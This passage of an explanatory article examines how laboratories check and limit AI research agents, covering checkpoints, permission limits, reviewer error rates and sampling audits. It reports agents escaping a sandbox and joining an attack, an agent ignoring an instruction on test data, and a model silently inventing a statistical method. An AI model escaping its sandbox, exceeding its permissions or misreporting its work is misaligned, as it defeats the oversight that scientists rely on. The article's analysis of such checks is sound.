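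Some criteria are harder to check. The problem on the origin of life requires that the new cells could "plausibly" keep dividing indefinitely, which experts would have to judge. The problem on freezing and reviving mice asks for more than 99% viability. If that means survival, reviving one mouse would be astonishing but far from enough, because a laboratory would need about 299 mice, all of which survive, to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%.

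The selection rule also leaves out a large part of biology. At least nine of the twelve problems require making something or demonstrating an ability. No one could write a pass mark in advance for questions such as what ART does for its virus or why nerve cells die in SMA. Solving all twelve problems would demonstrate an agent's extraordinary engineering ability, but its explanations of disease would still need other tests.

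A scientist can sometimes turn part of an open question into a checkable one. "Gene X drives SMA" could become "halving the activity of gene X in nerve cells grown from patients will increase their survival by at least 20% after four weeks, as counted by someone who doesn't know which cells received the treatment". The new claim is much narrower, and it could be true even if gene X matters little in the body. But an experiment can clearly show it to be false, and the agent cannot adjust it after seeing the result.

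### When is a check worth its cost?

Even when a check exists, a laboratory has to decide whether to pay for it. A simple formula illustrates the choice. Let *p* be the chance that an agent's result is right and *V* the value of acting on a right result. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong one, *d* the chance that the check catches an error and *c* the cost of the check. Then

$$\text{expected gain} = pV - (1-p)(1-d)L - c$$

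The first term is the benefit when the result is right, and the second is the damage when the result is wrong and the check misses it. The formula is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that the check never rejects a right result and that a detected error causes no further loss.

Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, a right result is worth 10 and a wrong one loses 100, perhaps because the laboratory would spend six months on the wrong gene. Without a check, *d* and *c* are both zero and the expected gain is 8 − 20 = −12, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the agent, even though it is usually right. With a check that catches 90% of errors and uses resources worth 1, the expected gain is 8 − 2 − 1 = +5.

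| Situation | *p* | *L* | *d* | *c* | Expected gain (*V* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Good, cheap check | 0.80 | 100 | 0.90 | 1 | +5 |
| Weaker check | 0.80 | 100 | 0.70 | 1 | +1 |
| Good, expensive check | 0.80 | 100 | 0.90 | 8 | −2 |
| Harmless errors, no check | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +7 |
| Harmless errors, good check | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 1 | +6.9 |
| Very reliable agent, no check | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +8.9 |
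| Very reliable agent, good check | 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 1 | +8.8 |

The check that catches 70% of errors, about the share that the better reviewer agents caught in published papers, barely makes the result worth using. If it also rejected 10% of correct results, as real reviewers can, the gain would fall from 1 to 0.2. The expensive check is still far better than no check, but the laboratory would do best to drop the result and look for one it can test more cheaply.

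A check is worth running when (1 − *p*)*dL* is greater than *c*. A laboratory might therefore let an agent draft a plot or sort a reading list unchecked, because an error there would do little harm and someone would probably notice it. The same condition explains how agents can be productive in mathematics even when most of their attempts fail. With a proof checker, *d* is close to 1 for errors in the proof and *c* is close to zero, so checking is worthwhile even if *p* is one in 1,000.

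The hardest number to estimate is often *p*, and a contaminated test can make it look much too high. Suppose the laboratory concludes from such a test that its agent is right 99% of the time. According to the table, it should then skip the check, apparently saving 0.1 per result. If the agent is actually right 80% of the time, the laboratory loses 12 per result instead of gaining 5. An error in *d* can be just as harmful. If *p* is 0.80 but the reviewer agent shares the first agent's blind spots, it might catch 30% of the errors instead of the expected 90%, turning the gain of 5 into a loss of 7.

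## How are limits on autonomy and human review applied in practice?

A laboratory rarely has good estimates of how often its agent is wrong or how serious each mistake would be, so it has to rely on simpler controls, such as checkpoints and permission limits. At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person approves, changes or rejects the next step. Permission limits restrict which files, tools and machines the agent can use between checkpoints.

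### Where the person stands

The earliest checkpoint comes before any work starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Science drafts a plan for a large computation, asks before using a new computing resource, and lets the scientist review or revoke any decision before it submits the job. A biologist can read the plan in a few minutes and might notice that the analysis would treat thousands of cells from six people as independent samples, but couldn't foresee a failure during the run, such as a download that stops halfway.

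DiscoveryAgent has a scientist choose the hypothesis between rounds of research. One agent reads a plain-language summary of the findings so far and proposes hypotheses, which the scientist edits, regenerates or replaces until one seems worth testing. While deciding, the scientist can also question an audit agent about the earlier work. The system then works alone until the round ends. Queen and colleagues call this hypothesis steering. They included it because, in earlier studies, ideas from language models looked novel at first but were less feasible, lost some of their novelty when researchers carried them out, and resembled one another across repeated runs.

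They also tested it on their project to predict how mutations affect proteins. The steered version did better than an autonomous run of the same system, and only one of 106 published baselines beat it. This is one comparison on one project, so some of the advantage could be luck. Steering seems less necessary when the agent has a clear score to improve. On the variable-star task, both Kosmos and DiscoveryAgent beat the expert-designed model without steering.

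Open-ended questions have no such score. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, tried its AutoDiscovery system with researchers from the US hospital group Providence. The system found hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers contributed their own knowledge.

Robin relies on people to do the laboratory work. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system proposed treating dry macular degeneration by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People tested the drugs it suggested, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. The best candidate was ripasudil, a type of drug called a ROCK inhibitor. People can therefore veto any experiment, but they still depend on the agent to suggest good ones. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that Robin takes its experiments from the literature and does not calculate which one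 would be most informative.

Kosmos involves the scientist only at the beginning and the end, which requires the least attention but gives an early mistake the most time to spread. A scientist using an ordinary coding agent can redirect it after every request, but has to break the project into small tasks and keep track of the evidence. A checkpoint between rounds is a compromise, probably a good one for projects that last months.

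### What an agent may touch

The simplest permission limit is read-only access, which lets an agent open the raw data but not overwrite it. A laboratory can also give the agent a fixed list of tools, or make it ask for permission before connecting to a new machine.

Software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction, as DiscoveryAgent did with the protein test data. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but one overlooked connection can be enough for it to escape. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped from theirs in July 2026 through a service they could still reach, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were doing security tests, so we can't infer from the incident how often a biology agent would leave its folder.

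Companies that sell laboratory software also limit which jobs the language model does. Buntz (2026), in *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, gives two examples, including Sapio Sciences, where the model turns a scientist's request into a database query and ordinary software retrieves the data. If the answer requires combining two searches, the model writes Python code that someone can test. The scientist sees the query alongside the result. Rob Brown of Sapio says the same query will always return the same answer, provided the model formulates it correctly. If the model misapplies a filter, the query would return the same wrong answer every time.

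Potato, the other company, lets the model read papers and propose ideas, but ordinary code calculates volumes, plans the movements of liquid-handling robots and simulates the hardware. This division is sensible because a language model may miscalculate a volume that a program can calculate exactly.

Permission limits also protect confidential data. Claude Science runs on the laboratory's own computers, so large datasets can stay where they are, but it still sends Claude the context needed for each step. A laboratory with patient records would want to know what that context includes.

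### A single-cell study, task by task

Suppose a biologist grows nerve cells from six people with SMA and six healthy people, and measures gene activity in 60,000 individual cells. The biologist could divide the work like this.

| Task | What the agent may do | Check that justifies the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Format plots from saved results | Act alone | Mistakes are usually visible and cost little to fix |
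| Fetch public data for comparison | Act, with a check | A fixed retrieval tool, and a sample count that matches the archive's |
| Remove damaged cells | Act, with a check | A table of how many cells each person lost, which the biologist reads |
| Group similar cells | Act, with a check | The groups stay much the same when software repeats the step with other settings |
| Name the cell types | Act, with a check | Known marker genes, with the biologist deciding unclear cases |
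| Compare patients with controls | Act after a person approves the plan | Labels that match the sample sheet, and a test on mixed groups |
| Search the literature | Act, with a check | Database lookups, and a person who opens the papers behind the main claims |
| Explain what causes the difference | Only propose | A laboratory experiment |
| Choose the next experiment | Only propose | The biologist's decision |

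A script can filter out damaged cells by discarding every cell whose share of mitochondrial RNA is above some threshold, since dying cells tend to have an unusually high share. But spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) kills nerve cells, so the filter might remove the cells the biologist wants to study. An agent can tabulate the percentage of cells removed from patients and controls without help, but someone who knows the disease should interpret the table. If the filter removed 40% of the patients' cells and 10% of the controls', the biologist should look at the discarded cells before going on.

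For the main comparison, the mixed-group test uses two groups of three patients and three controls each, which can be formed in 200 ways. Because the groups have equal numbers of patients, the disease should not produce a consistent difference between them, so a sound analysis should usually find few significant genes. An analysis that treats cells from the same person as independent will tend to find far too many. The mixed groups would still be balanced if all the patient and control labels were swapped, so the test would not detect that error, and the biologist also needs the sample sheet.

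The division in the table is only an illustration, and a better model might justify moving some tasks to "act alone". Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that fields decide how much checking each kind of result needs and revisit the decision with each new model. A laboratory could do this by running the new model on datasets its staff have already analysed by hand.

### What scientists say they want

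Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted agents to process large datasets, write code, document procedures and do repetitive administrative work. Several checked AI answers against the original publications because they worried that the tools would state subtle mistakes confidently or retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

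Ai2 groups their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Checking the final answer addresses only some of these concerns. A scientist may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent read confidential data without permission. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how developers test them. It proposes a benchmark that would, for example, penalise a coding agent for opening files outside its authorised area, but the benchmark is still a plan.

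Some of the scientists wanted to keep work for themselves for reasons other than accuracy. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from it, a concern that even a perfect reviewer agent would not resolve.

Other interviews suggest that people set firmer limits on AI in physical work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. Neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains, for instance, considered the surgery too high-stakes to risk an AI error.

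These studies are good at finding concerns that a questionnaire might miss, but they can't show how common those concerns are. Ai2 recruited from researchers it already knew through earlier surveys, and it builds research agents itself.

### What products offer and what scientists do

The features of Claude Science, DiscoveryAgent and Sapio's software allow careful review, but they don't show how many people read the plan before approving it. Scientists can also avoid the permission limits on a laboratory's own system by using a chatbot in another browser window. In a November 2025 Sapio survey of 150 bench scientists, 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts, according to Buntz. Sapio sells an alternative to those tools, so it has an interest in the result.

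The largest recent survey on checking comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day and that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the survey covered 637 active scientists in the US and UK, and the seven-hour average includes only those who reported a net saving. The survey also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output, and a shift toward safer research questions.

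In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Most of these scientists therefore check AI output, but the figures don't show what they check or whether they do it before relying on the result. The survey also covers every kind of AI, including chatbots used to polish a paragraph, so it is weak evidence about research agents. Hall adds that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

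Usage records are better evidence of behaviour than people's estimates of their own time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. They did so more often when the task needed more expertise, as we would hope. We can't tell from the messages how often they checked the other answers, because a scientist can open a paper or rerun code without telling ChatGPT.

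Scientists mostly give agents work that someone could check. In a study of 207,049 research sessions, Anthropic found that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% with Claude Code, its coding agent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. This division of work resembles the one in the single-cell example, but it may only reflect what the tools do well.

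Smaller studies suggest that few researchers hand over a whole project to AI. None of the participants in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) relied on AI for research from start to finish. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), one specialist refused to let AI extract data from papers, while another had largely replaced manual searching with AI. Participants had encountered fabricated publications and wrong citations, and now put less effort into finding papers and more into verifying them. Several found verification hard because the tools did not link claims to source passages.

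Detailed accounts of a laboratory's actual rules are rarer. One comes from Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers develop TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through a fusion plant. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team let coding agents write validation cases, in which the program has to reproduce published measurements. The team chose this task because the right answer is known in advance. In one trial, the agent had to implement a published model, and in the other it had to work out which physical processes explained the data.

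Each contribution must state how much AI was involved and include a readable log of the session. The project then runs automated tests and rejects any contribution that fails. An independent human reviewer must check every contribution that passes. Another agent may criticise the code first but can't replace the human reviewer. The project also treats code that adds bulk without improving anything as a defect, since an agent can write code faster than people can review it.

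Gusev and Bernal Neira worked in almost the opposite way. They gave groups of agents a field or topic in optimisation or physical science and told them to make progress without stopping. The agents chose the problems, and fresh agents reviewed the results. The researchers released the output unedited and estimated that they would need months to review it all. They disclosed this and plan to review the results before submitting any to journals.

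The evidence supports only a weak version of the claim that controlled autonomy is common. Most scientists seem to stay involved and do some checking. A few places have documented a formal division of tasks with a named check for each, but they are probably not typical, because their staff cared enough to write about it. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% thought they had adequate training, so many are presumably making up their own rules.

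### Which rules are binding?

Most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few authors declare it, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says in a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. An editor may have no way of knowing that an author broke this rule. The same problem applies to peer review. Many journals restrict or ban reviewers' use of AI, according to the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik. Yet more than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT study had used it to assess manuscripts, although some of those manuscripts may have been their own.

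NSERC, a Canadian research funder, lists joint principles for the responsible use of AI among the projects agreed at a 2025 meeting of funders called the Research 7. Such principles guide a laboratory but bind it only if a funder makes them a condition of its grants.

Drug companies are adopting a rule that a person must look at model-written text before it goes to regulators. "Nothing goes directly from a transformer model to an agency," Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told Buntz. Companies use the models for drafts, not final versions. The rule is company policy, so it binds employees but doesn't have the force of law.

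Idaho's requirement for a human reviewer is stricter. It comes from the software's quality-assurance plan, which follows a nuclear-industry standard with around 150 requirements. The project must follow the plan, although fusion software does not have to meet the nuclear standard. The rules on disclosing AI use are newer, and Bhave and colleagues propose them as guidance for other projects.

These rules are all meant to keep a person responsible for the result. At Sapio, the scientist signs the experiment even if the agent helped to design it. The signature establishes who is responsible, but not how carefully they reviewed the work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an agent's error causes harm and no human is clearly answerable. The essay it summarises suggests that institutions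 may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work.

### What the limits are meant to prevent

The most serious concern is harm to patients. The Hastings Center singles out medicine as an area where biased or fabricated output could do damage. The drug-development specialists who encountered invented papers were using animal evidence to judge how a drug might behave in people. An unnoticed false reference could have made a drug look safer or more promising than it was.

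Mistakes in the laboratory can quickly hurt someone. Ai2 gives temperature limits and toxic materials as examples of constraints that an agent must respect when it automates part of a protocol. A reviewer can check a report after an agent writes it, but a robot can't undo overheating a flask, so the check has to happen before the robot acts.

Less dramatic errors waste experiments. Ryan Kosai of Potato told Buntz that being 95% correct about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment. On a standard 96-well plate, a 5% error rate would leave about five wells with the wrong amount, and the scientist might not know which ones. Wasted experiments matter more when laboratories are already behind, and 41% of the scientists in the Google survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

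False claims can also enter the literature and mislead other researchers. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors and several peer reviewers had missed every one. An agent that later searches the literature could repeat such a citation, with a published paper as its apparent source.

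Accurate results can also be dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known nerve agents. Verifying those predictions would not have made them safe to publish, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want a separate decision about whether anyone should produce or release such results. They think people can no longer review everything AI agents produce, and would reserve human review for cases where an error or a discovery could do serious harm, especially irreversible harm. For physical dangers, they suggest controlling access to the laboratories, materials and equipment an agent would need to act on a harmful idea.

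## How well does human review work, and what does restriction cost?

Reserving human review for the most serious cases helps only if the reviewers notice the errors. Researchers have tested this by planting mistakes in a manuscript and asking reviewers to assess it.

### What reviewers miss

Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three such trials.

| Reviewers | Planted problems | Found on average | Also reported |
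|---|---|---|---|
| 221, at a general medical journal | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 16% of reviewers found none |
| 203 | 10 major errors | About a third | 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions |
| 522 | 9 major errors | 2.6 | Short training packages helped modestly |

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but if three work independently and each has a 68% chance of missing the unsupported conclusion, all three will miss it 31% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because experts are likely to miss the same flaws. Reviewer agents also tend to miss problems of interpretation, so a person and an agent could both approve the claim in the SMA example that gene X drives the disease.

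Training reviewers doesn't help much. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, searched five databases for randomised trials of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals. Interventions aimed at reviewers raised review quality by 0.20 standard deviations, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. If review scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average reviewer from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of reviewers who didn't receive the intervention.

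The best AI systems caught about 70% of the errors planted in recent preprints, roughly twice the share that people caught in these trials. The human trials used different papers and errors, though, so this doesn't show that AI reviewers are twice as good. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, reports lower rates from a test in which four language models reviewed 200 papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, each with one planted flaw specific to its field. The worst model caught 17.0% of the flaws and the best 60.5%.

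The trials may also underestimate the errors a scientist could find in an agent's work. A journal reviewer often sees only the paper, while a biologist who ran the agent knows the question, can read the code and will lose six months of work if the answer is wrong.

### Code that reproduces a wrong answer

Checkers can miss a lot even when they have the data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes an audit of 110 articles from 12 leading journals that all require authors to share their materials. The Institute for Replication ran the audit, mostly with small teams of volunteers who reran the analyses and tried reasonable alternatives. The original data and code reproduced about 85% of the published results. Yet 26 of the articles contained substantive coding errors, according to *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes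 Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), an article by a World Bank team that reviews research code.

Both figures can be true because rerunning a program tests only whether it gives the same answer again. If the SMA script swaps the patient and control labels, it will produce the same reversed list of genes on every computer. The auditors found similar errors, in which the code mislabelled the main treatment variable for many or all observations. Other articles used a different statistical model from the one they described, or duplicated observations on a large scale.

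Duplicated data can make a result look stronger than it is. If a table accidentally contains every patient twice, the averages stay the same, but the software counts twice as many patients, so the test statistic grows by a factor of √2. A difference with p = 0.10 becomes one with p = 0.02, and rerunning the code gives 0.02 again.

The audit probably undercounted the errors, because the teams may have missed some and only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. Not every error changed an article's conclusions, though. All the articles had already passed peer review, and most of the journals employ a data editor who checks that the code runs.

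Rewriting the analysis from scratch is a stronger test than rerunning it. Teams did this in different software for 23 studies and found major differences in three and minor differences in ten. They spent an average of 13 working days on each article in the audit, which few laboratories could spare for routine checks. An agent could rewrite the analysis with much less human labor, but it might misread the methods section in the same way as the agent it is checking.

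Agents' own code has the same weakness. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 97% right when they could run and revise their code, up from 79%. In every remaining failure, the code ran without an error but returned wrong numbers.

### Results that look right

People may also check less carefully when they get the result they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. No AI was involved. The applicants first read about six trials in which teaching matched to pupils' level had improved learning, then analysed data from an invented trial of the same idea.

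The trap in the data was that 99 stood for a missing test score, as the accompanying documentation explained. Applicants who left the 99s in found an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, which was positive for half of them, in line with the earlier trials, and negative for the other half. With the 99s removed, the programme showed almost no effect.

Among 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, only 7.8% of those who would see the expected result noticed the problem in the first question. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result made people almost 20% more likely to notice, a rise of only 1.4 percentage points, with borderline evidence (p = 0.051). They adopted the method behind this estimate after collecting the data. Their planned method gave an estimate of 1.0 point (p = 0.61).

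The more secure finding is that over 90% missed the error, whichever result they saw. The participants were applicants taking a test, not experienced analysts working on their own data. But nearly all had or were studying for a master's degree, and they had been given a file containing the information they needed.

If people check less carefully when a result looks right, they are especially likely to miss agents' errors, because language models are good at producing plausible results. A reviewer is more likely to recheck an outbreak date of 1922 than one of April 2014.

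The closest experiment with AI involved 758 business consultants rather than scientists. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, on tasks within a language model's ability, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. On a task just outside its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. This suggests that many accepted a bad answer they would have avoided on their own. The model is now old, and a current one would probably handle that task. But users still have to recognise which tasks are beyond a model, and its good work on other tasks does little to help them.

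Careful reading can still catch many errors. In an account published by Boston University, the lead statistician on more than 30 cardiology studies describes an AI pipeline whose quality control had passed mismatched DOIs, missing results and wrong statistics. Reading the code by hand revealed the cause, which was that the model had invented a method after a web search instead of applying an established one, without reporting this. The pipeline worked only after the statistician read almost every line of output and gave detailed instructions. Such reading can take a lot of work, and one case can't show how often it succeeds. Audit agents can reduce the work, but people using one in the DiscoveryAgent trial still found only about a tenth of the planted errors in an hour.

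### More output than anyone can read

Reading almost every line is impossible once agents write faster than people read. The agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month. Allowing three working days to check each item gives

$$53 \times 3 = 159 \text{ working days}$$

or more than seven months for one person. If the runs took four weeks, each working day of production created about eight days of review, so keeping up would require eight full-time reviewers.

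The three days are an assumption, which Gusev and Bernal Neira think is more likely too low than too high. The Institute for Replication's teams spent 13 days per article, and at that rate one person would need more than two years for the 45 papers alone. Checking these papers differs from the Institute's work, though, because most are theoretical and some of their proofs have already passed a computer check.

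Reviewers can spend much of their effort on results that turn out to be worthless. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project that screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13, about one in 15, were meaningful.

Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that people under this kind of pressure may approve work they have not read. Software companies, which adopted agents earlier, are already struggling with review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations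 relied on agents to review the code those agents had written.

In a brain study from October 2026, thousands of agents each analysed one part of a whole-brain atlas, according to Torres. The data came from Perturb-seq, a method that disrupts many different genes and measures how gene activity changes in each affected cell. The agents finished in minutes, while the researchers estimate that human analysts would have needed months.

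The researchers also ran a blind comparison, in which experts preferred these agents' interpretations to those of a single agent. This is good evidence that dividing up the work produced more convincing explanations, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Both interpretations could be wrong, and the experts could have preferred the one with more detail or a more familiar mechanism. A harder test would include interpretations of scrambled data, in which each agent received the results for the wrong gene. If experts liked those almost as much, we could learn little about the biology from their preference.

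The comparison of minutes with months also leaves out the time needed to check the results. An expert who spent ten minutes reading each of 3,000 interpretations would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Testing them in cells would take far longer.

### Would agents avoid the hard questions?

Critics can accept all this and still argue that limits on autonomy do more harm than good. One objection is that the limits steer research towards questions with easy tests. If an agent can work overnight on a problem with an automatic score but has to wait for a person on an open-ended one, a laboratory under pressure to publish will choose more problems that can be scored automatically.

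Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research, but not that restrictions are the reason. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study of 41 million papers that linked AI use to more output and citations, but also to narrower topics and less follow-on work. The study shows only an association and doesn't measure autonomous agents. Scientists may have used AI in fields that already had plenty of data. Attempts to make agents more reliable could narrow research further, since Google DeepMind warns that agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is already known.

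The usual reply is that an agent can still propose any explanation when its conclusions are restricted. A biologist can ask for 20 explanations of why nerve cells die in SMA and test the best one. This answers much of the objection, but the proposals still have to wait to be tested in a laboratory.

Funders could make the slow tests more accessible. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories, and that the company funds independent scientists to test agents' hypotheses. Such programmes would do more to keep researchers interested in hard questions than accepting agents' untested answers would.

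### The cost of waiting for approval

Restriction also slows useful work. Suppose an analysis has ten steps of an hour each, and the agent stops for approval after every step. If the scientist answers twice a day, the analysis takes five working days instead of ten hours. When the work concerns a disease without a good treatment, the delay also harms patients.

Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools that kept them closely involved, directing the research and checking each result before the work moved on. They report that this mostly made the agents stop and wait. When they stepped back, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had. Better models became available over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing supervision. Stepping back also postponed the checking, so they now have months of review ahead.

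A laboratory can recover much of the lost time by checking in proportion to the stakes. In the ten-step analysis, the scientist might approve only the plan and the main comparison, and let automatic tests cover the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira say some software teams already work this way, with people reviewing only the changes they consider risky. Under the expected-gain rule, the scientist's waiting time counts against a check, so a checkpoint that rarely catches anything important should be removed.

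For low-stakes results that arrive in large numbers, people can review a random sample. Suppose a laboratory wants evidence that fewer than 5% of an agent's cell-type labels are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, a random sample of 59 labels would contain no errors with probability

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

If experts check 59 labels and find no errors, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, even if the agent produced 10,000 labels.

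This calculation assumes that the experts catch every error in the sample. If they caught only a third, as reviewers did in the trials, they would have to check 179 labels and find no errors to support the same conclusion. The laboratory would do better to check fewer labels thoroughly. Sampling leaves time for this, since an expert who could spend only a few seconds on each of 10,000 labels can spend an hour on each of 59.

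Sampling can estimate how common errors are, but even when done carefully, it is a poor way to find a rare one. If one result in 1,000 contained an error that could harm a patient, a sample of 59 would include such a result only about 6% of the time. Anything that could cause serious harm therefore needs its own check, however well the agent does on average.

### Limits that go out of date

A third objection is that laboratories base their limits on old models. Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example from Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks, such as analysing data and running simulations, taken from real research.

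| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |

All four scores were available by September 2026. A laboratory that had tested Opus 4.8 and barred agents from this kind of work would have been right at the time, but keeping the rule could soon have deprived it of much useful help.

Limits on autonomy can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In one study, experts rejected both papers that an agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote about open research problems. ScientistTwo, a Google system, uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, and human reviewers rated its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and ScientistTwo's came with automatic scoring. Still, they suggest that a laboratory should test the whole system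 it plans to use rather than rely on published results for the model.

These examples support repeating the measurements more than they support abandoning limits. GPT-6 Astra still failed about a third of the tasks, and a biologist can't tell from its score how often it mislabels motor neurons. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose moving a kind of result from human to agent review when audits show that agents judge it at least as well as people, and moving it back if a later audit shows otherwise. The trials of human reviewers suggest that agents may meet this standard more easily than one would expect.

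A laboratory could write such a rule in advance, for example that an agent may label cell types without approval once an audit supports an error rate below 5%. The agents' permissions could then change without changing the rule. Staff would also have to fix the sample size beforehand or use a sequential design, which accounts for checking results along the way. If they kept sampling until the error rate looked acceptable, they would make the same mistake as an agent that reports only its best analysis.

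If each of the 59 labels needed half a day of expert work, an audit would take one person about six weeks, and a better model might be released before the audit was finished. The laboratory can save most of that effort in later audits by reusing the samples it has already labelled, as long as it keeps the answers private and regularly replaces some of the samples to limit contamination.
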